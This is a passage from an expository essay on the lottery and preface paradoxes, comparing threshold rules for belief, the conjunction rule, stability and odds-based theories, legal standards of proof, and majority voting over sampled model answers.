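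Another worry is that what someone may accept can depend on how finely they divide the possibilities. Suppose 19 of the 20 causes are in the company's own code and one is in an outside library. "The bug is in our own code" has a probability of 0.95, and an engineer who considers only these two options can accept it. But this claim amounts to denying that the bug is in the library, and if the engineer lists all 20 causes, collective defeat removes that denial along with the others. Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, another paper from the 1990s, reports Kevin Korb's general version of this objection, that one can turn almost any uncertain inference into a lottery. Doerpmund replies that once the engineer accepts that the bug is in the company's code, it follows that it is not in the library, and only the other 19 denials conflict. This works if the engineer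 may settle the broad question first, but Korb's objection is that the engineer may no longer do so after listing the causes in detail.

If collective defeat applied to books, it would wrongly rule out many ordinary beliefs. Pollock gives the example of colour vision, which is surely no more than 99.9% reliable. Among 10,000 independent colour judgments, at least one is almost certainly wrong. If that were enough to defeat all of them, nobody could justifiably believe that anything was red. People who have never been to Alaska also couldn't justifiably believe, from reading about it, that it exists.

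Pollock's proposed solution is that lottery claims make one another less probable, while the claims in a book do not. If 999,999 tickets have lost, the last one must have won. If 99 claims in the investor's report are true, the last one is no more likely to be false than before, and may well be less likely. If errors are independent, the probability that the report contains an error is 87% at first, but falls to 2% on the assumption that 99 of the claims are true. Pollock compares ignoring this drop to the gambler's fallacy. Before six tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least one tail is 63/64, but after five heads it is only 1/2, and a gambler who still relies on the earlier figure will bet too much on tails.

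The gambler has seen the five heads, but the investor has not checked the 99 claims. Pollock recognises that the truth of those claims is what is in dispute, so he adds the principle that evidence that undermines a reason takes priority over evidence that merely supports the opposite conclusion. His example is a warning light that looks green through a window and white on a camera next to it. A white light means that the room is full of green gas, which would make the light look green through the window, so people should trust the camera.

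That seems right for the light, because the camera is reliable. But the 99 particular claims in the report have only about a 14% chance of all being true, so assuming that they are is a poor basis for dismissing the 87% chance of an error. Pollock still concludes that a reader may believe that everything in the book is true. In a footnote to the 1994 paper, he puts the probability that this particular book contains a falsehood at zero. An investor who relied on that figure and signed a contract requiring a flawless report would be in breach 87% of the time.

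### Lotteries that behave like prefaces

Pollock's distinction also depends on an incidental detail of how the organisers run the lottery. *The 6-49-Lottery Paradox* (Neufeld and Goodwin, 1998) shows that some real lotteries have the formal structure of the preface. In a 6/49 lottery, players choose six numbers from 1 to 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible combinations. Several players may choose the winning combination, or none may. If 65 million tickets have independent random combinations, each is almost certain to miss the jackpot, but there is a 99% chance that at least one will win it. Learning that all the other tickets have lost doesn't make the last one any more likely to win.

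By Pollock's reasoning, then, it is fine to believe that every ticket will lose. But in a lottery that always has exactly one winner, the same reasoning forbids believing that any particular ticket will lose. Neufeld and Goodwin conclude that his treatment of these problems depends on the process that produces the winning tickets or the errors in a book, but that the reasons he gives seem unrelated to the actual processes.

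Doerpmund challenges the distinction with a lottery whose tickets do count against one another. It has a million tickets, and one draw in 100 has no winner. Learning that some tickets have lost makes each remaining ticket more likely to win, as in an ordinary lottery, but it also makes it more likely that the draw has no winner. If all but one of the tickets have lost, the chance that there is a winner falls from 99% to about 1 in 10,000. Pollock uses this same pattern to dismiss the error in the preface, so his method again permits the belief that every ticket will lose.

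A preface can turn into a lottery, too. Suppose a reliable auditor tells the investor that the report contains at least one error, without saying where. If errors are independent, this lowers the probability of each claim only from 0.98 to 0.977, still above the threshold of 0.95, and raises the expected number of errors only from 2 to 2.3. But now, if any 99 of the claims are true, the remaining one must be false, so collective defeat would require the investor to reject all 100. Before the auditor spoke, Pollock would have let the investor accept the whole report.

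## Rejecting the rule that accepted claims may be joined

Kyburg responded to the lottery paradox by accepting very probable claims without allowing them to be joined. He still let people draw conclusions from one accepted claim at a time. If A guarantees B, B is at least as probable as A, so it passes any threshold that A passes. An investor who accepts "revenue grew by 8%" may therefore accept "revenue grew".

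If a claim with two parts, such as "revenue grew and the lawsuit is over", passes the threshold, the investor may accept both parts. But the investor may not infer the whole claim from its parts, because each part can pass while the whole fails. Kyburg (2013) expects this difference between a collection of sentences and a single sentence that joins them in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s. The difference is another reason to care how software splits a text into claims. If the software cuts a sentence in half, the investor may not use the halves together unless someone also rates the original sentence.

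Giving up the conjunction rule also keeps contradictions from spreading. Kyburg imagines a database that describes a million-ticket lottery with one winner and also contains, for every ticket, the claim that it will lose. The database also records that a coin lands heads between 49% and 51% of the time. Kyburg's method draws a conclusion only if every largest possible group of entries that can all be true together supports it. Every such group supports a probability of 0.49 to 0.51 for heads, so the database does too. But one group leaves out the claim that ticket 1 will lose, and in that group ticket 1 wins. The database therefore supports no conclusion about ticket 1, even though "ticket 1 will lose" is one of its entries.

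### Working out a threshold from beliefs

Richard Foley gave a well-known defence of the threshold rule in *The Epistemology of Belief and the Epistemology of Degrees of Belief* (1992). If a probability of 0.999999 isn't enough for believing that a ticket will lose, hardly any ordinary belief about the world is probable enough either. Foley accepts that someone who believes this about every ticket will have one false belief. Giving up all million beliefs would avoid that error but also lose 999,999 true ones.

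We can't use the rule to tell much about what someone believes until we know their threshold. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use the two paradoxes to infer a person's threshold from their beliefs. Suppose someone believes that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery with 20 tickets, but not in one with 19. Their threshold is then above 18/19 (about 0.947) and no higher than 19/20 (0.95), the probabilities of losing in the two lotteries.

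A preface puts an upper limit on an author's threshold for belief. Suppose an author believes nine claims but also believes that at least one of them is false. Ten beliefs that each have a probability above 0.9 can't contradict one another, so the author's threshold is at most 0.9. If the same author refuses to believe that a ticket will lose in the 19-ticket lottery, no single threshold fits both answers. Either the threshold changes with the subject or the author's confidence doesn't follow the laws of probability. One could ask a program with a hidden threshold the same questions.

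### Why the most accurate set can be contradictory

Foley's comparison of one error with 999,999 truths suggests a more general argument about accuracy. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* traces this argument to the philosopher James Joyce, who defended the laws of probability by arguing that following them makes degrees of confidence more accurate. Others have since applied the idea to outright belief.

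Suppose a true belief gains R points, a false one costs W points, and having no belief scores zero. If a claim has probability p, believing it scores on average

p × R − (1 − p) × W

This is positive exactly when

p > W/(R + W)

A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits someone who considers a false belief 19 times as bad as a true one is good. Kenny Easwaran proved the result first, and Dorst uses it in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* to defend the threshold rule.

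The score of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores, so the best set includes every claim above the threshold. In the earlier debugging example, with 20 possible causes, the tool's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to R = 1 and W = 9. If the tool accepts all 20 denials and the claim that one of the causes is to blame, it always has 20 truths and one falsehood, for a score of 11. Leaving out one denial makes the set consistent but lowers the average score to 10.5. The smaller set scores 20 if the omitted cause is to blame, which happens 5% of the time, and 10 otherwise. If the tool rejects all the denials, as Pollock recommends, it scores 1.

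Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2015), in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence*, replace consistency with a weaker requirement. A set of beliefs fails it if some other set would be at least as accurate however the facts turn out, and more accurate in some cases. The tool's contradictory set meets the requirement, because any set that beat it in this way would also have a higher average score, and none does. Believing both "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" fails when an error lowers the score more than a truth raises it. At most one of the two is true, so believing both scores below zero, while believing neither scores zero.

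Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher also asked what to believe for the sake of accuracy, but did not arrive at a threshold. Dorst attributes this solely to their requiring from the start that beliefs include everything that follows from them. Someone who thinks this requirement is justified by something other than accuracy can keep it, but has to explain why it is worth a lower accuracy score.

The accuracy argument's weak point is its assumption that scores add up, which doesn't fit a loan contract that requires every statement to be true. Dorst argues that a threshold remains even if the value of a new belief depends on which other beliefs someone holds. But his argument still assumes that adding the same true belief to the same set improves the score equally whether the other beliefs are true or false. Under the contract, another true claim adds nothing if the report already contains a false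 one. The accuracy argument therefore supports accepting each of the 100 claims, but gives no reason to sign for all of them.

R and W can also differ between claims. Dorst uses this to explain why people may say they think a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875, but won't yet believe in a new particle whose probability is 0.9. For the investor, an error about the lawsuit might count 99 times as much as a truth, and an error about the office address only four times as much. The thresholds would then be 0.99 for the lawsuit and 0.8 for the address.

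### The objection from ordinary argument

Giving up the conjunction rule seems to make ordinary reasoning impossible. Kowalewska (2021), in *Reasoning Without the Conjunction Closure*, gives the example of someone who agrees to go for a walk with a friend if the afternoon is free and the weather is good. This person believes that tomorrow afternoon is free and also believes that the weather will be good. When the friend suggests meeting tomorrow, the person objects that they never said they believed both together.

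More generally, someone could accept A, accept B, accept that A and B together guarantee C, and still refuse to accept C. Most arguments have more than one premise, so if this refusal is always reasonable, it is hard to see how people could persuade each other by argument.

Foley replies that people can reason with some attitude other than belief, such as acceptance. Kowalewska objects that this leaves belief with very little role, and that the replacement may face the same difficulty. Foley's reply does not help the investor, who accepts claims in order to use them as premises.

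David Christensen gives a better reply in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), where he argues that logic applies to degrees of confidence. Someone who is 98% confident that revenue grew by 8% must be at least 98% confident that it grew. Outright beliefs don't also have to be consistent or include everything that follows from them. Christensen considers a historian who has written a long, careful book in a field where every earlier book has contained mistakes. Under the conjunction rule, the historian would have to believe that this book contains none and is therefore the first flawless book in the field, although nothing in the historian's evidence supports that.

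On this view, arguments from several premises still have force, because the sum of the premises' uncertainties limits how much anyone can doubt the conclusion. The force weakens as premises are added. The person invited for a walk has no excuse for refusing if they are nearly certain of both the afternoon and the weather. Kowalewska makes the refusal sound normal by rewriting the conversation so that the person may need to see a doctor that afternoon and yesterday's forecast of good weather was wrong.

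Makinson calls the conjunction rule "lossy", like the compression of a digital image. Each use can lose some probability, but no more than the uncertainty of the claim being added, so a few uses on very probable claims do little harm. Some other familiar steps can do much more, such as assuming that a probable claim stays probable when evidence is added. Given a company's annual report, it may be 98% probable that revenue grew, but a later correction may make it certain that revenue fell. The correction reduces the probability of growth to zero, whereas joining two claims that are each more than 50% probable always leaves some probability.

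Wheeler (2005), in *On the structure of rational acceptance*, holds that a satisfactory solution to the two paradoxes needs a logic in which whatever follows from acceptable claims is itself acceptable. Wheeler finds that Hawthorne and Bovens can represent the acceptance of uncertain claims but don't supply such a logic.

Some rules preserve acceptability without any loss, though they are much weaker than ordinary logic. One lets people join an accepted claim to a certain one. Another applies to three mutually exclusive possibilities, such as a bug being in module 1, 2 or 3. If, for every pair of modules, a claim is acceptable assuming the bug is in one of that pair, then it is acceptable assuming the bug is in one of the three. Makinson recounts that he and Hawthorne conjectured in 2007 that a short list of rules was enough to derive all the others with finitely many premises. Paris and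 Simmonds disproved this in 2009 by finding an infinite and "very intricate" family of rules that cannot be derived from the list. People are unlikely to reason this way in practice, so tracking the loss looks more useful.

### Refuting someone by contradiction

A common way to refute people is to show that their claims contradict one another. If contradictory beliefs can be reasonable, the person could apparently admit the contradiction and keep all the claims.

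How much the contradiction matters depends on how many claims produce it. When several claims can't all be true, the probability of any one of them is at most the sum of the others' uncertainties, because if that one is true, at least one of the others is false. Suppose four claims, each with a probability of 0.98, together contradict a fifth. The fifth then has a probability of at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so accepting it is a mistake. If a witness confidently makes three statements that can't all be true, at least one of them has a probability of no more than 2/3.

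In the debugging example, the same calculation does not refute the last denial. The first 19 denials, together with the claim that one of the causes is to blame, contradict it. But the uncertainties of the 19 denials add up to 0.95, so the last denial can still have its actual probability of 0.95. The calculation does not refute a preface either. The uncertainties of the investor's 100 claims add up to 2, so the claims can't show that "this report contains an error" is even slightly improbable.

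Makinson proposes tolerating a known contradiction when the smallest contradictory group of claims is large and removing the contradiction would have serious drawbacks. A writer could delete the apology for remaining errors from the preface of a long book, but that would be overconfident. Deleting enough claims to be sure that no errors remain would leave a very thin book. Rechecking every claim is the best option, as long as the extra accuracy is worth the time. Even suspending judgment can do harm, because someone who won't believe that a friend's lottery tickets will lose may say nothing while the friend goes bankrupt.

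Makinson does not say exactly how many claims it takes for a contradiction to become tolerable. This is a drawback of the position, because under the conjunction rule every contradiction shows that something has gone wrong. Without the rule, people have to check how many claims were involved and how certain each one was.

### Reasoning with a few levels of confidence

These replies seem to require people to do a calculation before every inference, which they rarely do. Kowalewska proposes rounding confidence to a few levels and memorising which combinations are safe. A scale might have seven levels: "certain" (1), "almost certain" (0.9), "quite confident" (0.7), "no clue" (0.5), 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A person believes a claim only if they place it above "no clue".

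For independent claims, two rules then cover every case. A person may believe a conjunction if they are almost certain of at most four of its claims and certain of the rest. They may also believe it if they are almost certain of at most one claim, quite confident of at most one other, and certain of the rest. The first rule stops at four because 0.9^4 is about 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, while 0.9^5 is about 0.59, which rounds to 0.5. With 11 levels there are six rules, and with 15 there are 18. If the claims depend on one another, the person has to judge each one assuming the earlier ones are true, as in the chain rule.

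Kowalewska tested the method with a simulation that drew a million probabilities evenly from the range 0.5 to 1 and randomly combined some of them into 10,000 conjunctions of two to four independent claims. It then checked how often the rounded levels gave the same verdict as exact multiplication, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Same verdict as exact multiplication | Share of accepted conjunctions that deserved it | Share of deserving conjunctions that it accepted |
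|---|---|---|---|
| Join all accepted claims | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 7 levels | 87% | 98% | 59% |
| 15 levels | 93% | 99.7% | 77% |

Agreement rose to 98% with 51 levels. The conjunction rule's 32% is the share of conjunctions that had a joint probability above 0.5, so believing none of them would have been right 68% of the time. Seven levels improve on that by 19 points, and most of the remaining mistakes are on the cautious side.

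"The right verdict" here means the verdict that the exact probability gives, even if the conjunction is false. A conjunction with a probability of 0.51 counts as rightly believed, although such conjunctions are false almost half the time. The simulation also makes all the claims independent and treats every probability above the threshold as equally common, so its percentages don't apply to a real report. Seven levels are too few for the investor anyway, because 0.85 and 0.97 both round to 0.9. Kowalewska notes that higher thresholds need more levels for similar results.

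### How many claims a memo can use

The investor can apply the position without any new logic by limiting the total uncertainty of the premises behind each conclusion. If conclusions must also have a probability of at least 0.95, that limit is 0.05. Two claims from the report have a total uncertainty of 0.04, but three would exceed the limit.

Besides the claims about revenue and the lawsuit, the investor's memo depends on the unstated premise that a company in this position can carry the loan. The first two claims leave only 0.01 of the uncertainty the investor allows, so the investor would have to be 99% sure of this premise, and few people could be. The argument therefore falls short of the investor's own standard, even if they would accept all three premises separately. If checking with the court reduces the uncertainty about the lawsuit from 0.02 to 0.001, the unstated premise needs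 a probability of only 0.971.

The limit applies to each conclusion separately, so the investor can still use the whole report, for instance in 50 arguments with two premises each. Each conclusion is then at least 96% probable, but joining all 50 would bring back the original problem, because the uncertainties of the 100 premises add up to 2.

Software can easily break the limit by saving a conclusion as "accepted" without recording which claims it came from. Suppose a program combines two claims from the report, saves the conclusion, and later combines it with another conclusion saved in the same way. After three rounds, the result depends on eight claims and its guaranteed probability has fallen to 0.84, though each step appeared to use only two accepted premises. Kyburg warns against simply adding an accepted conclusion to the evidence that supported it.

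Kowalewska gives an example of small errors adding up. In 1991 a Patriot missile-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, counted time in tenths of a second, and each count was off by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours its clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds, enough to misplace an incoming missile by half a kilometre. The system failed to detect a Scud, which killed 28 people.

A program can avoid the corresponding mistake by storing each conclusion with a list of the original claims behind it. It should add up the uncertainties of those claims, counting each claim once even if several steps used it. For example, if two conclusions both rest on the claim about revenue, the program should count that claim's uncertainty of 0.02 only once when it combines them.

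## Keeping the rule by changing what counts as acceptable

Dropping the conjunction rule was the earliest response to the lottery paradox, but most philosophers came to think its drawbacks were too serious. According to Douven in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, they tried instead to replace the threshold rule, but are still far from agreeing on a replacement. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proved, under weak assumptions, that any such replacement must depend on more than each claim's own probability.

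### Exceptions for lottery claims

The smallest change is to let people accept any highly probable claim unless it resembles a claim about a lottery ticket. Pollock's collective defeat does this by excluding any claim that is essential to a contradiction among claims above the threshold. Douven and Williamson show that this excludes every claim that is less than certain, not only claims about lottery tickets.

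The claim "revenue grew" has a probability of 0.98, and an unrelated fair lottery has 25 tickets and one winner. For each ticket, the claim "either revenue did not grow or this ticket will lose" is at least as probable as the ticket's losing (0.96), so all 25 of these claims pass the investor's threshold of 0.95. If revenue grew, however, they imply that every ticket will lose, which is impossible. "Revenue grew" therefore belongs to a contradictory set of very probable claims. It is also essential to the contradiction, because the other 25 claims are all true if revenue did not grow. The investor then has to give up "revenue grew" because of an unrelated lottery.

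One could try to repair the rule by counting only sets in which any two claims make each other less probable. Douven and Williamson reply that this exempts too much. If an investor has 149 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.98, the repaired rule lets them accept all 149 along with the claim that at least one is false, and together these claims are contradictory.

Douven and Williamson also prove a general theorem about conditions that refer only to probability and logic. Suppose the 20 equally likely causes in the debugging example are 20 functions in the code, and some such condition makes "the bug is not in function 20" acceptable. The functions differ only in their labels, so the condition must make the same denial acceptable for every other function. The conjunction rule then combines the 20 denials into a contradiction. The same argument works for any uncertain claim about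 the bug, because every such claim rules out at least one function.

*The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* replies that this theorem shows less than Douven and Williamson claim, although it does identify the unacceptable claims in lotteries with equal chances. The theorem assumes all possibilities are equally likely. A theory can therefore satisfy it by allowing no uncertain claims to be accepted in those cases and allowing more when some possibilities are likelier than others.

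### Beliefs that survive new evidence

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) requires a belief's probability to stay high as evidence comes in. A set of possibilities is *stable* if it remains more likely than not after any evidence consistent with it. A person chooses a stable set and believes exactly what follows from it. These beliefs are all true if the actual situation is in the chosen set, so they can't contradict one another and are more likely than not to all be true.

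The most damaging evidence would rule out everything in the set except its least likely possibility, while leaving everything outside the set open. A set S is therefore stable exactly when

probability of the least likely possibility in S > total probability of everything outside S

Suppose 12 of the 20 functions belong to the payment module, five to login, two to search and one to email. The probabilities that the bug is in each module are then 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Payment alone is a stable set, since its probability of 0.6 is more than the other three modules' total of 0.4. Payment and login together are also stable (0.25 is more than 0.15), as are payment, login and search (0.1 is more than 0.05). Payment and search are not, because search's 0.1 is less than the 0.3 total for login and email.

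A bold engineer may therefore believe the bug is in the payment module, even though the probability of that is only 0.6. A more cautious engineer may believe that it is in payment or login (0.85), or only that it is not in email (0.95).

The cautious engineer who chooses payment and login believes exactly the claims with a probability of at least 0.85, and so follows both a threshold rule and the conjunction rule. A threshold of 0.9 would break the conjunction rule, because "the bug is not in email" (0.95) and "the bug is not in search" (0.9) would both pass it, but together they have a probability of 0.85. Leitgeb reconciles the two rules by letting the probabilities determine which thresholds are allowed. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues continue this work by studying when the beliefs above a threshold include everything that follows from them.

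If the engineer asks which function contains the bug, each of the 20 possibilities has a probability of 0.05. A set that omits any of them is not stable, because no remaining function is more probable than an omitted one. The only stable set contains all 20, so the engineer can believe only that the bug is in one of the 20 functions. Any fair lottery gives the same result.

On the same evidence, the engineer may believe that the bug is in the payment module if they ask about modules, but not if they ask about functions. Leitgeb has since considered how serious this dependence on context is and how to reduce it, in a chapter that Douven summarises.

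### Comparing each possibility with the likeliest

*Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (Lin and Kelly, 2012) recommends a rule based on odds. A person using the rule divides each possibility's probability by that of the most likely one, rejects the possibility if the ratio is below a fixed limit, such as 1/3, and accepts whatever follows from the rejections. In the example with four modules, the engineer rejects search and email, whose ratios are 0.17 and 0.08, but keeps login, whose ratio is 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. The engineer therefore accepts that the bug is in payment or login. In a fair lottery every ratio is 1, so the rule rejects nothing.

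Isaac Levi had described this rule earlier but rejected it because it had no justification from decision theory. Lin and Kelly defend it by considering how beliefs should change with new evidence. In their example, ticket 1 wins a lottery with probability 1/2, and tickets 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each. Someone who accepts any claim with a probability of at least 3/4 accepts that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and therefore concludes that ticket 1 will win. This person then learns that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, and ticket 2's chance of losing falls to 2/3. Both are below the threshold, so the person stops believing that ticket 1 will win, even though it has become more likely to win.

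Setting different thresholds for different claims can prevent this, but it creates another oddity. A person may accept that ticket 2 will lose if they learn that ticket 3 wins, and also if they learn that ticket 3 loses, yet refuse to accept it beforehand. With three or more tickets, every choice of thresholds below 1 leads to one of these two problems. (Kyburg avoids the first by never joining the two claims about losing tickets.)

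The odds rule avoids both because ruling out some possibilities doesn't change the odds between those that remain. The engineer can record which possibilities are much more likely than which others, and use that record to revise their beliefs without recalculating any probabilities. The result is the same as updating the probabilities first and then applying the rule.

This approach can make the engineer drop a belief that is consistent with new evidence. Suppose tests clear the payment module. The probabilities of login, search and email become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and search now stays because 0.25/0.625 is 0.4. The engineer now accepts "login or search" and no longer accepts "payment or login". Under Leitgeb's theory, an engineer who had chosen payment and login would now believe that the bug is in login.

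Lin and Kelly think it is often right to drop such a belief. In their example, an acquaintance called Nogot shows you car keys, so you believe that either he or another acquaintance, Havit, owns a Ford. If you then learn that Nogot doesn't own a Ford, you lose your main reason for believing that either of them does. Lin and Kelly prove that, for questions with at least three answers, no sensible rule can keep beliefs matched to the probabilities if it always revises beliefs by simply adding any evidence consistent with them. A sensible rule, among other things, never accepts a contradiction and sometimes accepts uncertain answers.

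### How the question changes the answer

Neither theory can be applied without a list of possibilities. The table applies both to the same bug, with the possibilities divided in three ways, and to the investor's 100 claims, assuming independent errors. The odds rule has a limit of 1/3.

| Question | Strongest belief from a stable set | Belief under the odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which module has the bug? | Payment (0.6) | Payment or login (0.85) |
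| Which of the 20 functions has it? | Nothing informative | Nothing informative |
| Which payment function, or which other module? | Nothing informative | Login or search (0.35) |
| Which of the 100 claims are true? | At least one | All of them (0.13) |

If only the payment module is split into its functions, the odds rule rejects the whole module, although it has a 60% chance of containing the bug. Each payment function has a probability of 0.05, a fifth of login's 0.25. Lin and Kelly allow weights that could correct this, with larger weights for more specific answers. Weights of 1 for email and for each payment function, 1/2 for search and 1/5 for login would give every possibility the same weighted probability, and the rule would then reject none of them. But the result then depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

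The investor's report creates opposite problems for the two theories. A report with one particular error is 49 times less probable than a report with none, since 0.98/0.02 is 49. Under the odds rule, the investor therefore rejects every combination that contains an error and accepts that the report is flawless. The rule compares each combination with the most likely one separately, so it doesn't account for the 87% total probability of the combinations with errors. With a limit of 1/100, the investor concludes only that there is at most one error, which still has a probability of just 40%. Lin and Kelly's rule preserves consistency and the conjunction rule here, but it doesn't make the accepted set probable.

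Leitgeb's theory never permits a belief that is less likely than not, but adding a single claim to the report can sharply weaken what the investor may believe. With 34 claims, the chance that all are true is 50.3%, so the investor may believe that everything in the report is true. With 35 claims, the chance falls to 49.3%, and the strongest belief the investor may hold is that at least two of them are true. With 100 claims, the investor may believe only that at least one is true. The investor can avoid this by asking about each of the 100 claims separately, but each question is then a different context, and the theory doesn't permit combining answers across contexts.

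### When accepted claims become evidence

A program that reads a report from top to bottom could treat each accepted claim as true when it judges the next. Kyburg describes a version by Choh Man Teng, which accepts a claim if it is probable enough given the claims already accepted. This is stricter than only rejecting claims that would cause a contradiction, because the program can stop accepting claims well before one arises.

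Suppose the debugging tool applies this method to the 20 functions with a threshold of 0.9. It first accepts that the bug is not in function 1, which has a probability of 19/20. Given that, the probability that the bug is not in function 2 is 18/19, or about 0.947, so the tool accepts this too. It stops after ruling out 11 functions, because the probability for function 12 is only 8/9, or about 0.889. The tool therefore accepts that the bug is in one of functions 12 to 20. This conclusion is consistent, but its probability is only 9/20, or 0.45.

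If another engineer runs the tool from function 20 downwards, it accepts that the bug is in one of functions 1 to 9. The two conclusions can't both be true, even though both runs use the same evidence and threshold. Kyburg notes that combining the results from all the orders brings back the contradiction. Accepting only the conclusions reached in every order avoids the contradiction, but then the tool can't draw any uncertain conclusion about the lottery.

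The philosopher Gilbert Harman also let people use the claims they have accepted as evidence, hoping to keep both the conjunction rule and the principle that high probability is enough for acceptance. In *The Sequential Lottery Paradox*, Douven argues that this principle and Harman's proposal together lead to another paradox.

Accepting the most probable claims first would settle the order, but the result can be even less plausible. Kyburg considers a rule by Keith Lehrer, which accepts a highly probable claim only if it is more probable than any claim that conflicts with it. In a lottery with a million tickets whose chances differ very slightly, the rule first accepts that the least likely ticket will lose, then that the next least likely will lose, and so on until only the most likely ticket is left. It then accepts that this ticket will win, although its chance may be barely above one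 in a million.

The method doesn't help with a long report either. If the investor's 100 claims are independent, each still has a probability of 0.98 given the earlier ones. That is above the threshold of 0.95, so the program accepts them all, even though the probability that they are all true is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

### A stricter test for longer reports

Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, keep both the threshold rule and the conjunction rule by raising the probability required of each claim as the number of claims grows. Each of n claims must reach the Bonferroni threshold, 1 − δ/n, where r = 1 − δ is the probability that the whole set must reach. Even if the whole set need only be slightly more likely than not (r = 0.51), each claim must reach 0.755 in a set of two, 0.951 in a set of ten and 0.9951 in a set of 100. Bonzio and colleagues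 use this threshold to ask what a person would have to be like to believe everything in a book they had written. They call the resulting attitude "quasi-dogmatism", because it limits belief to what is nearly certain. They explore this position without defending it.

With r = 0.51, claims with a probability of 0.98 are acceptable in a report of up to 24 claims. If the investor adds a 25th claim with the same probability, the requirement rises to 0.9804 and none of the 25 claims meets it.

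Gerhard Schurz has found an upper limit on how many claims can be joined, which Bonzio and colleagues compare with their own result. If no claim has a probability above 0.98 even when all the earlier ones are true, a set with a joint probability of at least 0.51 can contain no more than 33 claims. So the investor can always join 24 claims, but can join more than 33 only if the truth of some makes others more probable.

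Bonzio and colleagues also describe a way to add claims without weakening the guarantee for the earlier ones. The first claim may use half of the permitted uncertainty, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the permitted amount, even with infinitely many claims. For a joint probability of 0.95, the first claim needs a probability of 0.975, the second 0.9875 and the tenth about 0.99995. A program could use this rule without knowing how long a report will be, but because each claim must meet a higher threshold than the one before, a statement that easily passes on the first page could fail on the second.

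### Proving two elements of a lawsuit

Bonzio and colleagues suggest that a judge might set a very high standard for each piece of evidence so that the whole body of evidence is credible. Civil courts in the United States don't raise the standard when a case has several parts. A standard jury instruction, quoted in Clermont's *Beliefs and Probabilities* (2023), requires the plaintiff to prove every essential element of a claim "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that each element is more likely true than not.

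Suppose a plaintiff must prove two elements: that Dave caused an accident and that whoever caused it was negligent. If each has a probability of 0.6, both meet the standard of proof and the plaintiff wins. But if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

Clermont argues that the law is right because jurors' degrees of belief measure how far the evidence has proved a claim and are not probabilities. Jurors might believe to degree 0.6 that Dave caused the accident and disbelieve it to degree 0.1, leaving 0.3 uncommitted because the evidence is incomplete. On this view, belief in two claims together is the smaller of the two degrees of belief. If jurors believe each element of a case to degree 0.6, they believe the whole case to degree 0.6, whether it has two elements or ten.

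Clermont applies the same rule to the preface. The author's belief in the whole book is as strong as the belief in its weakest statement. The admission of error is a bet about human fallibility and follows the ordinary laws of probability. Lottery tickets involve only chance, so Clermont doesn't allow people to combine beliefs about them.

One objection is that a verdict can be wrong however jurors measure their beliefs. Clermont quotes a version by the philosopher John Williams, in which two claims each have a probability of 2/3 but a joint probability of 4/9, which justifies believing that they are not both true. If each of two independent elements is true in 60% of cases, courts that find for the plaintiff in 100 such cases should expect to be wrong in 64. As a probability, the minimum is the highest value the joint probability can take (the upper Fréchet bound), and it is correct only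 if the weaker element is never true without the other. Elements that rest on the same witness may come closer to meeting that condition than independent ones, but the law applies the same rule to both.

Clermont replies that turning beliefs into betting odds treats missing evidence as if it were chance, and so exaggerates the doubt. This objection has some merit when evidence is thin. If jurors divide the uncommitted 0.3 equally, each element has a probability of 0.75 and the two together have 0.56, enough for the plaintiff to win by either method. A third such element lowers the joint probability to 0.42, while the minimum stays at 0.6.

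Even Clermont accepts that the number of claims eventually matters. He says that in a book with a thousand or a million statements, the number itself is evidence of a mistake and can reduce belief in the whole book below disbelief in it. He doesn't say how many statements that takes, and a juror who uses only the minimum couldn't tell when there were enough.

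## Contradictions from majority votes and from incoherent confidence

A court with several judges can contradict itself even if every judge is consistent. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) describes judges who must decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. One majority may find that the defendant did it and another that the contract prohibited it, while most judges find the defendant not liable. A program that combines several answers from one model can produce the same kind of contradiction.

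### Voting claim by claim

Suppose the investor asks a model about the company three times and takes a majority vote on each claim.

| Sampled answer | Revenue grew | The lawsuit is over | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each answer is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another, and none of the three answers contains all of them.

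*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that numbers can conflict in the same way when experts estimate quantities such as GDP per worker. Suppose three answers give a company's workforce as 100, 200 and 300 people, and its revenue per employee as $100,000, $300,000 and $200,000, respectively. The total revenues are then $10 million, $60 million and $60 million. The median workforce is 200, the median revenue per employee is $200,000 and the median total is $60 million, but 200 × $200,000 is only $40 million. The average workforce and average revenue per employee also multiply to $40 million, while the average total is $43.3 million.

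A program holds such a vote whenever it bases its confidence in a claim on the share of sampled answers that contain the claim, as *DECK* (2026) suggests for long texts. A threshold on that share is a quota. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a rule with a quota of one half, which returns a model's answer if at least half of the other samples support it. The rule is harmless for one answer to one question, but a program that applied it to every claim in the table would accept the contradictory set.

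Even when the majority verdicts contradict each other, the vote shares obey the laws of probability if they all come from the same set of answers, and each answer is consistent and gives a yes or no on every claim. This is because the share for a claim is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the set asserts it.

### A quota that prevents contradiction

Call a contradictory set *minimal* if removing any one claim makes it consistent, and let m be the size of the largest minimal contradictory set among the claims at issue. A program never accepts a contradictory set if it requires a share above

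(m − 1)/m

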